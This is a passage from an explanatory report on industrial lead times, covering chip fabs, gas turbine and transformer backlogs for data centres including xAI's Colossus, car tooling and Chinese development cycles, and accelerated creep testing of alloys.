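The gap between the two countries grew from 55 days to 276, or about nine months. VerWey attributes part of the slowness in the United States to permits. But the count starts when construction starts, so permits needed before then can't explain the nine months, though they do make the whole project longer. Permits needed later, for example to store chemicals or expand the site, could explain some of the gap.

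The timing also suggests that permits were not the main cause. The principal federal environmental laws were already in force in the 1990s, when American factories took only slightly longer to build than Taiwanese ones. The amount of practice builders got changed more. The United States went from 55 projects to 22, while Taiwan kept building at the same rate. China went from 14 projects to 95, and its average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way if companies prefer to build where building is quick. The averages also mix small, simple factories with huge ones.

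A comparison from Exyte, which builds chip factories, avoids some of that problem. One of its executives told an industry publication that a large factory in Taiwan had recently taken about 19 months, and that one of the same size in the United States would take twice as long (TrendForce, 2025). The American figure includes design and permits, but the Taiwanese one may not.

TSMC's first Arizona factory took about 43 months, roughly twice the Taiwanese average. Nearly two years of that came after the first machines arrived, compared with about one year planned for the second factory. The first machines may have arrived before the building was finished, but most of the extra time probably came from installing and starting up the equipment, where TSMC reported its labour shortage. The effects of labour and experience are hard to separate, because a country that has built few chip factories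 has few people who have equipped one. The second factory's delay had more to do with subsidies and demand.

Removing permits would therefore help mostly at the start. Congress has already exempted some subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review, but they still need state and local permits.

Unlike TSMC, which brought a proven process to Arizona, Rapidus has to develop a 2-nanometre process and learn to manufacture with it. It had working transistors in July 2025, 22 months after breaking ground, which is about when an average Taiwanese factory would have started production. But it doesn't plan to start mass production until more than four years after breaking ground.

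### Building before the orders arrive

Most ways to get a factory sooner involve spending money before anyone knows how many chips customers will buy. Wei told investors in July that every customer gives TSMC an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several customers may each expect to win the same business. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it commits to new capacity.

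A chipmaker could build the structure early and leave it empty. If the machines are available when demand appears, production could start about a year later, as TSMC plans for its second Arizona factory, rather than three years or more. VerWey puts the building at 20% to 40% of the cost of a new factory. The Texas plan budgets $14 billion of its $22.6 billion for machines and equipment, mostly in 2030. If TSMC built everything else and demand failed, it would have up to $8.6 billion tied up in an idle site, costing up to $430 million a year at 5% interest, plus maintenance. The company could still use the building for a later generation of chips, perhaps after altering it.

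Ordering machines early removes a different wait but puts more money at risk, since machines cost more than the building and go out of date faster. A large company can limit the loss by sending an unwanted machine to another factory. TSMC, for example, had nearly 20 under construction in October 2026. Rapidus, with one plant, would have to cancel the order or find a buyer. As long as ASML's machines are scarce, one chipmaker's early order mostly makes another wait longer.

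Copying a proven factory reduces the time needed for design, qualification and raising the yield, because engineers already know which settings work. But the copy makes an older product. When the first Arizona factory started making 4-nanometre chips in volume, TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan for about two years. The company keeps its newest processes in Taiwan at first so that factory engineers can work closely with its researchers. If demand for the older generation disappears, the owner has to find other work for a fully equipped factory, though it may be able to adapt some of the machines to a neighbouring generation.

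Builders can also assemble sections of pipework and cleanroom in a workshop while others pour the foundations. This saves time and moves work away from a site that is short of skilled labour. But engineers have to settle the layout earlier, and a late change can turn finished sections into scrap. If the company cancels the factory, the sections may be hard to use in another building.

Converting an existing plant avoids most of the construction. TSMC is adapting 5-nanometre machines in Tainan to make 3-nanometre chips, and plans to close two old factories that use smaller wafers and reuse the space for its advanced business. This approach leaves little new investment idle if demand falls short. The main drawback is the lost output, since 5-nanometre chips still brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC also has limited old capacity to convert, so it is building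 three new 3-nanometre factories at the same time.

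## Powering a data centre: gas turbines, transformers and xAI's Colossus

Once a factory has made the chips, their owner needs a data centre with enough electricity to run them. A site with 100,000 AI processors of the 2024 generation uses about 150 megawatts (MW), as much as a small city. The owner can draw the power from the grid, which often means waiting for a new substation or new lines, or generate it on site, usually with gas turbines. Either way, the site needs transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for use. Shan and colleagues mention in their report on Jalapeño that grid delays repeatedly take longer than building the data centre.

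### Delivery times in 2026

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about two thirds of the world's capacity to make gas turbines (BloombergNEF, *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*). In October 2026 GE Vernova told investors it had sold several slots for delivery in 2032 (Ehsan, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, 2026). Javier Cavada, a Mitsubishi Power executive, said the wait was five years or more (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Siemens Energy says the wait for its products in general is three years or more (Utility Dive, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026).

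Large transformers take about as long. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites PwC analysts' estimate of up to four years, and Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary* (2026) gives around five years.

Waits for a grid connection vary by location. They can reach ten years in northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres, according to *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*, a BusinessGhana article on findings by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

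Waits from before the rush give a rough idea of how long the equipment takes to make. Cavada says turbines took two years just after the pandemic, so at least three of today's five years are probably queue time. Transformer waits averaged about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a US government advisory council. A broker quoted in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* promises a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings.

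| Item | Quoted wait | Making it (rough) | Waiting for a slot (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 6 years | Up to 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Large transformer | 4 to 5 years | About 1 year | 3 to 4 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 10 years in the busiest areas | About 1 year for a substation, far longer for a new transmission line | The rest |

### Backlog divided by output

Little's law gives another estimate of the queue. If a factory delivers orders at a steady rate, a new customer waits for roughly

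queue time = order backlog ÷ yearly output.

Manufacturers count gas turbine orders and shipments in gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract at the end of September 2026 and had shipped 5 GW in the previous three months, a rate of 20 GW a year. At that rate, the backlog would take 6.1 years to clear.

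GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). If it makes 20 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, it will clear the present 116 GW backlog in mid-2031, after about 4.8 years. That is consistent with the company selling slots for 2032.

| Manufacturer | Backlog, GW | Output, GW a year | Queue, years |
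|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, at today's output | 122 | 20 | 6.1 |
| GE Vernova, with planned expansion | 122 | 20 rising to 30 | 4.8 |
| Siemens Energy, firm orders only | 69 | 15 to 16 | 4.3 to 4.6 |
| Siemens Energy, with expected reservations | 90 to 100 | 15 to 16 | 5.6 to 6.7 |

Siemens Energy's own figure of three years or more is shorter than either result. The company is also adding capacity, and some customers probably book delivery dates later than the earliest available because their power stations won't be ready any sooner.

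GE Vernova's backlog is still growing. The company signed 11 GW of orders and reservations in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped 5 GW. The 6 GW difference is more than three and a half months of production at 20 GW a year.

Some of the turbines in the queue may never be built. Of the 116 GW that GE Vernova had under contract in July, 63 GW were reservations, for which customers pay a deposit to hold a place on the production line. If a third of those customers dropped out, the queue would shorten by about a year without any increase in the rate of production.

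### Casting a blade

In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, name rotor forgings and hot-section blades as the main bottlenecks in gas turbine supply. The blades sit just behind the burners, in gas that can be hotter than their alloy's melting point. They survive because cool air flows through narrow channels inside them.

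To form the channels, a foundry makes a ceramic core and moulds wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers dip the wax into ceramic slurry many times, letting each coat dry, to build up a thick shell. They melt out the wax, fire the shell and pour in molten nickel alloy under vacuum. The most demanding blades have to solidify as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. The foundry therefore draws the mould out of the furnace slowly. At two millimetres a minute, a 30-centimetre blade takes two and a half hours, and one stray crystal can ruin it. Afterwards the foundry dissolves the core and heat-treats the blade, and machinists grind it to shape, drill cooling holes and have it coated.

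The rotor starts as a huge steel ingot. A forge presses it into shape, heats and cools it in a long, controlled process, and uses ultrasound to check it for hidden cracks. Few forges can handle pieces that large, and many of them already supply several turbine makers.

All this takes months, far less than five years. Software might reduce the number of scrapped blades, which would raise output from the same furnaces. Manufacturers have also overlapped steps. According to the EPRI experts, some large turbines have left the factory without rotors or blades, which crews installed later on site so that work on the rest of the power station could proceed.

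### Winding and drying a transformer

A large transformer has a core of thin steel sheets with copper coils around it. Engineers usually design each one for a particular site, and AI could speed up this design work. Workers then cut and stack the steel and wind the coils, with layers of paper insulation between the turns. Much of the winding on the biggest units is still skilled manual work and takes weeks.

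The paper insulation in a transformer absorbs moisture from the air, and damp insulation can break down at high voltage. The factory therefore bakes the coils and core under vacuum, typically for days. More heat would dry the paper faster but damage it, so this step has a minimum time. Technicians then fill the tank with oil, let it soak in and settle, and test the transformer at voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, they may have to take it apart, repair it and dry it again.

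### Waiting for the grid

Before connecting a large customer, a utility calculates whether the extra demand would overload its lines on the worst days of the year. Each applicant's demand affects the results for those behind it in the queue, so engineers may have to repeat the calculations when one drops out. The IEA says in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the growing number of data-centre projects is straining planning and regulatory systems and delaying connections.

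Faster thinking should help a great deal with the calculations, but the utility may still then have to order a transformer and wait in the same queue as other buyers. A new transmission line can take much longer than a substation because it also needs land and permits along its whole route.

### Why manufacturers don't just build more

Turbine makers are expanding, and BloombergNEF expects the industry's yearly capacity to grow from about 67 GW to 102 GW by 2030. But Siemens Energy expects demand of 110 to 120 GW a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). If both forecasts are right, queues will keep growing until at least 2030.

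Almost all the new capacity from the three big companies will come from existing plants. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026. But more assembly space is of little use without more blades and forgings, and the companies that make those need new buildings and trained workers (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2025). A new supplier also has to prove that its parts are good enough, which takes longest for single-crystal blades.

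Construction labour is also scarce. American electricity demand hardly grew for 15 years, so the industry trained few people, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*. Contractors that can build gas power stations are booking projects through 2031, so a turbine that arrived early might have nobody to install it.

Manufacturers are also cautious about expanding because, after earlier booms, some closed plants or went bankrupt. S&P Global puts American orders for heavy-duty turbines at 51 GW in 2025, a level last seen in the early 2000s. Orders averaged less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades, so a factory built to supply 51 GW a year would have been about 80% idle in an average year.

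The same could happen again. Siemens Energy estimates that demand without data centres is 70 to 80 GW a year. If data-centre orders disappeared after the planned expansion, roughly a quarter of the industry's capacity would be idle. Expanding cautiously is also profitable for now, since GE Vernova expects to charge about 50% more per kilowatt for orders in 2026 than in 2025. As in chip factories, running near full capacity keeps costs down but makes customers wait longer.

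In March 2025, Bill Newsom, the head of Mitsubishi Power's American business, suggested to Semafor that technology companies could take on some of the risk by signing long-term supply contracts, which would help manufacturers persuade their shareholders to expand. No such contracts had appeared by then. Deposits for production slots also shift risk to buyers, but to a lesser extent.

Transformer makers are in a similar position after years of low profits. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in Virginia that should become the largest of its kind in the United States by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production at a new plant in North Carolina in early 2027. Until then, American buyers will depend on imports, which supplied about 80% of large high-voltage units in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

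### Colossus in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first large data centre running without waiting for most of this. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project, later called Colossus, on 5 June 2024. Musk said on 22 July that training had begun there, and on 2 September that all 100,000 Nvidia processors had come online that weekend, 122 days after work started. Counting back puts the start at about the beginning of May. Nvidia repeated the figure of 122 days that October and added that training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. Musk later said that data-centre companies had quoted 18 to 24 months for the same job.

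xAI saved the most obvious time by moving into an empty factory where Electrolux had made ovens. The building already had walls, a roof and a small grid connection. Crews installed the power, cooling and network equipment side by side, and xAI rented a large fleet of mobile cooling units instead of waiting for a permanent plant.

The electricity took longer. Each processor needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and the grid could power only part of the cluster for the first year.

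| Grid supply in Memphis | MW | Processors it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Existing connection | 8 | 5,000 |
| After a quick upgrade, about August 2024 | 50 | 33,000 |
| After a new substation, about May 2025 | 150 | 100,000 |

Rented gas turbines on trailers made up the shortfall. In late August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted at least 18, with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. That capacity plus 50 MW from the grid is almost exactly what the full cluster needed, so Musk's September announcement is plausible. The July claim can only have applied to part of the cluster.

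Colossus took about four months to start running on temporary power and a year to get enough grid power for the original cluster. xAI could rent turbines at short notice because other companies had already built them, many for oilfields and emergencies. The rental fleet is limited, so a dozen companies could not all have done the same that summer.

### The dispute over the turbines

xAI ran the turbines without air permits. The company and the county health department took the view that temporary units didn't need them if they stayed in one place for less than a year. Environmental lawyers disagreed. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and Memphis already had poor air. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and have lived with heavy industry for decades. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 turbines on the site, with a capacity of about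 420 MW.

In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI. City officials published air tests that found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. On 2 July the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, valid until 2 January 2027, and local groups appealed. xAI removed many of its other turbines as grid power arrived.

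In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that turbines are exempt from permit rules if they sit on trailers. That makes the quickest part of the Colossus method harder to repeat legally. xAI also put turbines in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, to power its second site, Colossus 2, and the NAACP's lawyers challenged their use without permits in 2026. Shan and colleagues describe Colossus 2 as relying heavily on its own generators while its grid connection lags far behind.

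Permit review is partly meant to assess how a plant will affect people living nearby. xAI gained months by starting its turbines before the authorities had worked out whether this was allowed, and residents breathed the exhaust in the meantime.

### Reserving early or paying more

A customer can reserve a turbine before securing a site or a permit and use the wait to arrange both. This is at-risk work because the customer could lose its deposit. It can take years off a single project, but it doesn't increase the number of turbines the factory makes. If many developers reserve slots for projects that may not happen, the queue also makes demand look higher than it is.

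Paying for faster delivery has a similar effect. Siemens Energy says customers, especially data-centre companies, are willing to pay for it. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, told analysts in August 2026 that so much capacity had gone to data centres and the United States that many other buyers had put off their decisions.

### Smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries

Developers who can't get a large turbine often buy several small ones. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, describes a Texas data-centre project that ordered eight smaller turbines from Italy's Ansaldo Energia, with the first due in 2027. This saves several years but uses more fuel, since a small turbine on its own typically turns less than 40% of the energy in gas into electricity, while a large plant that also uses the waste heat can exceed 60%.

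Buyers of smaller turbines also face queues. Orders for turbines under 20 MW reached a record in 2025, according to the EPRI experts, and data centres now compete with utilities for those of 30 to 100 MW. Turbines derived from jet engines need parts that airlines also want.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it and come in small factory-built units. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, says it delivered a system to the software company Oracle in 55 days. But Bloom couldn't deliver that quickly if many more buyers switched to fuel cells, because it planned to reach a capacity of only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a tenth of GE Vernova's backlog, or 12 GW, would take six years to make.

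Batteries can't replace a power station, because something has to charge them. They are more useful for covering brief shortages, because a 150 MW site needs only 300 MWh of storage to run for two hours, compared with 3,600 MWh for a full day.

Owners can get more power from existing turbines, for example by cooling the incoming air with a fine mist, and EPRI is studying upgrades that could add 10% or more to output. Repairing old blades also leaves more new blades for new turbines.

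### Standard designs

If utilities agreed on a few standard transformers, factories could skip much of the design work and their workers could practise the same windings. Factories could also build units before they had a buyer, and sell a transformer to someone else if an order was cancelled. This would raise production and shorten the wait, but the paper insulation would still take just as long to dry.

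Patrick Tarver, the broker who promises delivery in 12 to 14 months, thinks buyers largely cause the shortage themselves, because utilities stick with familiar manufacturers and their approval rules exclude others. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and POWER Magazine could not confirm how widespread the problem is. Still, if idle factories exist, approving them would be much faster than building new ones.

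### Accepting an interruptible supply

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours could connect before the utility finishes strengthening the grid. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take about 76 GW of new demand this way if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, equivalent to 22 hours at full power.

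The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on individual lines, so some sites would still have to wait. A company training a model can save its progress and pause, while one answering users' questions would need batteries, generators or a second site. For a project facing years in the queue, cutting grid use for 22 hours a year is a small sacrifice. This method doesn't take a turbine or transformer slot from anyone else until the spare capacity runs out, though each new site still needs its own transformers.

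## Tooling a new car: dies, moulds and the shorter Chinese development cycle

A carmaker may sell hundreds of thousands of copies of one car. To make them cheaply it needs hard tooling, which is heavy metal tools cut to the exact shape of each part. Dies are matching blocks that press sheets of steel or aluminium into doors and bonnets. Moulds are hollow blocks in which molten plastic sets into bumpers and dashboards. These tools take months to make, and the carmaker can't start volume production without them.

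### Making a die

A large panel usually goes through several dies in a row. The first draws the sheet into its basic shape, and the others trim the edges, fold the flanges and punch holes. Designers must shape the first die so that the sheet neither tears nor wrinkles. In 2001 AutoForm, which sells software for this work, said it took an average of one to two weeks with conventional design software.

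Toolmakers then carve a full-size foam copy of each die, pack it in sand and pour in molten iron, which burns away the foam and takes its place. The casting can weigh ten tonnes or more and needs days to cool, since it may crack or warp if removed from the sand early. MachineMFG's *Automotive Stamping Dies* describes the casting and machining stage as inflexible and warns that late design changes waste a lot of time and money.

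A milling machine then cuts the casting to its final shape. If the surface measures three square metres and the cutter makes passes half a millimetre apart, it travels six kilometres, which takes 20 hours at five metres a minute. Rough cuts, hardening and assembly take longer, but a die still spends much of its time in the workshop waiting for a free machine or press.

| Step, for a large outer panel | Rough time |
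|---|---|
| Planning the pressings and designing the dies | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Foam copy and casting | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Machining and assembly | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Trial pressings and correction | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Total | 5 to 9 months |

Disagreements can lengthen the first step. The Fabricator, a metalworking magazine, describes a customer who insisted on bends that were too tight for the planned number of pressings. By the time the customer gave way, engineering had used 65% of the time for designing and building the die, which was finished six weeks late. A fast simulation that both sides trusted might have settled the argument in a day.

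### Why the first parts don't fit

When the press opens, the metal springs back. Most of each bend is permanent, but some of it is elastic, like the flex in a ruler, and disappears when the pressure is released. For a simple bend,

share of the bend lost ≈ 3 × strength × bend radius ÷ (stiffness × thickness)

Strength here is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. The table shows what happens to a one-millimetre sheet after a press bends it 90° around a ten-millimetre radius. Strength and stiffness are in megapascals, a unit of stress.

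| Metal | Strength | Stiffness | Springback | Error at the edge of a 50 mm flange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steel | 200 | 210,000 | 2.6° | 2 mm |
| Aluminium alloy | 150 | 70,000 | 5.8° | 5 mm |
| High-strength steel | 800 | 210,000 | 10.3° | 9 mm |

Body panels often have to be accurate to about half a millimetre. Toolmakers bend the sheet too far so that it springs back to the right angle. But if the strength of the high-strength steel varies by 10% between deliveries, the edge still moves by almost a millimetre.

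A real panel curves in several directions, and the metal stretches by different amounts across it. Hammett, Geddes and colleagues, who studied die correction with Ford and General Motors, found that toolmakers struggle to fix every faulty area at once without spoiling others. The toolmakers press some parts, measure them, grind the die or weld metal onto it, and press again. Each round is like a respin in chips, except that the toolmaker can usually correct the same die instead of casting a new one.

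Plastic parts have a similar problem because plastic shrinks as it cools. If a bumper 1.5 metres long shrinks by 1%, the mould has to be 15 millimetres longer than the part. Thick areas also cool more slowly than thin ones, which can warp the part.

According to The Fabricator, toolmakers used to joke, before forming simulation, that they designed dies while the dies were in the press. By 2008 the German firm Allgaier was using Tebis software to build the expected springback into the die's surface, which reduced the number of corrections (Tebis 2008). Better predictions from AI could reduce it further. If a die needed two rounds of correction instead of five, at two weeks per round, it would be ready six weeks sooner.

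### Quick tools for prototypes

Carmakers can get prototype parts sooner from tools that wear out quickly or work only once. Toolmakers can make a die from soft zinc alloy or resin in weeks, and it will press dozens or hundreds of panels. A laser can then trim the edges, so nobody has to make a trimming die.

A 3D printer can build a sand mould for cast metal parts straight from the design file by gluing thin layers of sand together. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla was testing designs for very large body castings this way. Checking a design took two to three months, compared with six months to a year with a metal mould.

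A foundry has to break a sand mould to get the part out, so each part needs a new mould. Hard tools cost more but last far longer. A set of dies that costs $1 million adds $10,000 to the cost of each panel if the carmaker presses 100, and $1 if it presses a million. *Die Stamping*, a supplier's guide, recommends hard dies for runs of hundreds of thousands of parts or more, despite the long wait. Parts from quick tools may also differ in thickness or strength from production parts, so engineers have to repeat some tests when the hard tools are ready.

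### Two years or four

Carmakers outside China have traditionally taken about four years to develop a car. McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* gives up to 45 months for mass-market makers and about 24 for Chinese makers of electric cars. Carscoops (2026) gives three to five years for established Western companies and about two for Chinese ones. According to Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026), some Chinese companies now take around 18 months and a few have tried to do it in 12.

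These figures are hard to compare because companies start counting at different points and a "new" car may share most of its parts with an old one. Still, differences in definition don't explain the whole gap. World Auto Forum's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* cites a finding that the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands.

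### Renault's Twingo

The French carmaker Renault used Chinese methods to develop its electric Twingo, a small city car for Europe. It began the design in France, did most of the engineering at its Shanghai development centre, ACDC, and builds the car in Slovenia. Development took 21 months, according to Ampere, Renault's electric-car business (*Twingo E-Tech Electric*, 2025).

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
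| November 2023 | Renault shows the design in public |
| Late March 2024 | Renault settles the basic concept |
| April 2024 | Engineering starts |
| About January 2025 | Prototype |
| About June 2025 | Preparation for production |
| November 2025 | Launch event in Paris |
| About January 2026 | The 21 months end |
| April 2026 | Cars reach dealers |

The Slovenian news agency STA reported the start of engineering. Naso's *The Renault Twingo's Chinese revolution* gives nine months from concept to prototype and five more to the next stage. The dates for the prototype and production preparation were estimated by counting forward with those durations.

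As with OpenAI's chip, the total depends on where the count starts. ChinaEV Home's *Renault Banks on Retro Design, China Supply Chain for New Twingo E-Tech* (2025) explains that Renault counts from when it fixes the concept. The Twingo took about 29 months to get from its first public showing to dealers.

The time saved also depends on the comparison. In *What Renault's new EV reveals about the global auto industry* (Beardsley, 2026), Olivier Laik, who runs Renault's small-car range, says a Twingo would normally have taken 42 months to develop, twice as long as with the new process. But Ampere says Renault saved about a year compared with a similar vehicle, which implies a normal time of about 33 months. The Renault 5, another recent electric car, took three years.

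### What made it faster

The Twingo uses the Renault 5's platform, the basic structure under the body, and shares many of its parts. A reused part needs no new design or die. Chinese carmakers often reuse more than 70% of their components, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which also reports that Geely took some projects from choosing suppliers to mass production in six months. Six months is near the bottom of the range for making a single large die, so Geely probably reused most of the tools or ordered new ones early.

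Renault's teams also worked in parallel, with some testing parts while others were still designing the car. Carmakers can also overlap design and tooling. Once designers know roughly how big a door will be, the toolmaker can cast the die with spare metal and make the rough cuts, leaving the final surface until the design is fixed. This work is at risk, because a big design change would turn the casting into scrap. Japanese carmakers worked like this in the 1980s. *The Machine That Changed the World*, a 1990 book based on research at MIT, put their die development time at about 14 months, compared with 25 for American companies.

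Faster decisions may have mattered as much as faster engineering. ACDC settled technical questions in a day, while Renault's European teams took a week. If 20 such decisions lay on the critical path, this would save about four months. Renault also offered fewer versions of the Twingo. Its Megane electric car comes in about 220 combinations, while Chinese makers average around 15, according to Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks*. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that simpler ranges save one to three months.

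Autocar reports that simulation has cut the number of physical test models Renault needs by 53%, saving nearly a year. Ampere says the entire new approach saved about the same amount of time, so the two estimates must overlap. Some of the benefit from simulation probably came earlier, when Renault cut its development time from four years to three.

Renault's designers use AI to turn a sketch into a rough 3D model in seconds, a job that used to take a modelling team one or two days. They also use it to predict airflow around the car. These savings could add up over many rounds of design. Carscoops reports that AI could soon help Chinese carmakers cut development time from two years to 18 months, which would be a speed-up of only about a third.

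Suppliers were close by, and Renault's engineers began designing many parts themselves and sending manufacturers exact specifications, which removed several rounds of discussion. ACDC could also get parts quickly from Chinese companies that already supplied electric-car makers.

Long working hours help too. Beardsley gives an average of 48 hours a week for Chinese workers in 2022 and 35 for German car workers, though these are different kinds of workers. Even if Chinese engineers worked 48 hours and every task sped up in proportion, 42 months would shrink only to about 31. Some steps, such as waiting for iron to cool or for winter to arrive, take just as long however many hours people work.

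### What stayed slow

Renault planned to cut development time by 41%, but the time for the final stage, preparing for production, by only 26%. ChinaEV Home reports that the Twingo's tooling cost 31% less than usual, but that doesn't necessarily mean it arrived sooner, because toolmakers still had to cast, cut and correct the tools.

Laik told Beardsley that much of the usual 42 months goes to road-testing cars in different seasons, at different altitudes and in corrosive conditions. If the Twingo prototype was ready in January 2025 and development ended a year later, engineers had one full summer and parts of two winters. They could fix faults during the tests instead of waiting until the end, but they still had to wait for the seasons to change.

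Some Chinese companies seem to have saved time by testing less. Wang Xianbin, of Gasgoo's research institute, said in September 2026 that 12-month projects leave some suppliers only three to four months for development and testing. Wang said that if a team has cut everything else and is still late, it can only cut verification.

### Faults and recalls

China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) reports that one electric-car maker did only 2,000 of its 10,000 door-handle tests on real handles and simulated the rest. Simulation can miss a fault that nobody thought to include, such as ice in a mechanism. During a heatwave in Chongqing in summer 2026, many owners of one brand reported leaking air suspension that left their cars unusable. Zhu Xichan, an engineering professor at Tongji University, told the newspaper that rust complaints often come from skipped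 humidity and corrosion tests.

The scale of the problem is harder to judge. Nine carmakers recalled 4.276 million electric and hybrid cars in China in 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, which links the recalls to hidden door handles. These handles sit flush with the door and can be hard to open after a crash or in freezing weather. They were fashionable across the industry, so the recalls are weak evidence against short schedules. Carmakers with longer schedules also have large recalls. Ford, for example, recalled more than ten million vehicles in the United States in 2025.

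A better test would compare faults per car with development time across models of the same age. AutoTechInsight suggests that slower Western testing often produces more robust and consistent cars, while Chinese companies can correct some faults within weeks or months instead of waiting for the next version.

### Two winters and one summer

Chinese regulators have decided to intervene in how carmakers test new cars. Electric cars previously had to complete 15,000 kilometres of reliability driving, half the distance required for petrol cars, according to Seol (2026), in *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져*. In July 2026 the national committee for car standards proposed raising this to 30,000 kilometres. In August several government departments began a year-long campaign against poorly tested technology and cars that differ from the version the maker tested.

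On 10 October the industry ministry and three other departments published draft rules that go further. Carmakers would have to test several cars of each new model for at least a year, through a winter, a summer and another winter. They would also have to test important systems such as batteries and driver assistance themselves instead of relying on suppliers' reports, according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026). Carmakers could not sell a model until it had completed the tests. The rules would apply from January 2027, but by early December the departments did not appear to have published a final version.

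A car that covers 600 kilometres a day meets the 30,000-kilometre requirement in 50 days. The seasonal requirement takes much longer, and the wait depends on when the prototype is ready. A prototype ready in January can finish its second winter a year later. One ready in April has to wait until December for its first winter and then needs another year, so it finishes about 20 months after it was built.

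Companies can avoid some of this wait by testing cars in the southern hemisphere, where winter comes in June, or in climate chambers. The *National Business Daily* reports that the draft allows both if they work as well as ordinary road tests, but that carmakers would still have to test on real roads for any combinations of conditions they can't reproduce. If officials apply the one-year minimum strictly, a 12-month project would need finished prototypes on its first day. A company that took nine months to build a prototype, as Renault did, would need at least 21 months in total.

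## Proving that a material or part will last: creep, ageing and stress tests

A year of road tests can show how a new car copes with heat and frost, but not what condition its battery will be in after ten years. The most direct way to find out is to use it for that long, but few companies can wait. Engineers therefore test materials and parts under harsher conditions than they will meet in use, usually at a higher temperature, and calculate from the results how long they would last in normal use. The acceleration factor is how many times faster something ages in the test than in use. With a factor of ten, a one-year test covers ten years of use, provided the harsher conditions only speed up the usual damage and don't cause a new kind.

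### Twelve years for one alloy

Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Heat lets atoms move inside the metal, so a part that carries its load easily on the first day may sag, crack and break years later. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020), creep begins to matter at about half the melting point, measured from absolute zero. For a nickel alloy that melts at around 1,350 °C, that is roughly 540 °C.

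Most of today's power reactors run at about 290 °C, but some proposed designs would run at more than twice that. Designers of these hotter reactors used to have only five approved materials to choose from, and could use none of them above about 750 °C. Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, can work at up to 950 °C, but it first had to be added to the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, in which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) lists approved materials and the stress each may carry. The project to add it took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million. ASME gave its final approval in autumn 2019.

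In a creep test, technicians put a metal rod about six millimetres thick in a furnace and hang a weight from a lever that pulls on it. Instruments record how far the rod stretches until it breaks or reaches a chosen length. Wright and Lillo (2015), in *Progress Report on Alloy 617 Time-Dependent Allowable Stresses*, describe tests at 750 to 1,000 °C, some of which they expected to last up to seven years.

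The researchers combined their results with older ones to get breaking times for 296 rods. Much of the older data came from reactor programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, and those rods tended to last longer, probably because most of the older metal contained over 12% cobalt. Manufacturers now usually add less. Old records can save a lot of testing, but here they would have made the modern alloy look stronger than it is.

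The load a part can carry depends heavily on how long it has to last. In Wright and Lillo's preliminary figures for 850 °C, the safe stress based on breaking strength is 35.6 megapascals for a life of 1,000 hours and 15 megapascals for a life of 100,000 hours.

### Trading temperature for time

Engineers predict long lives from shorter tests with the Larson–Miller relation, which dates from 1952. For a given stress, it treats the following quantity as constant:

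T × (C + log t)

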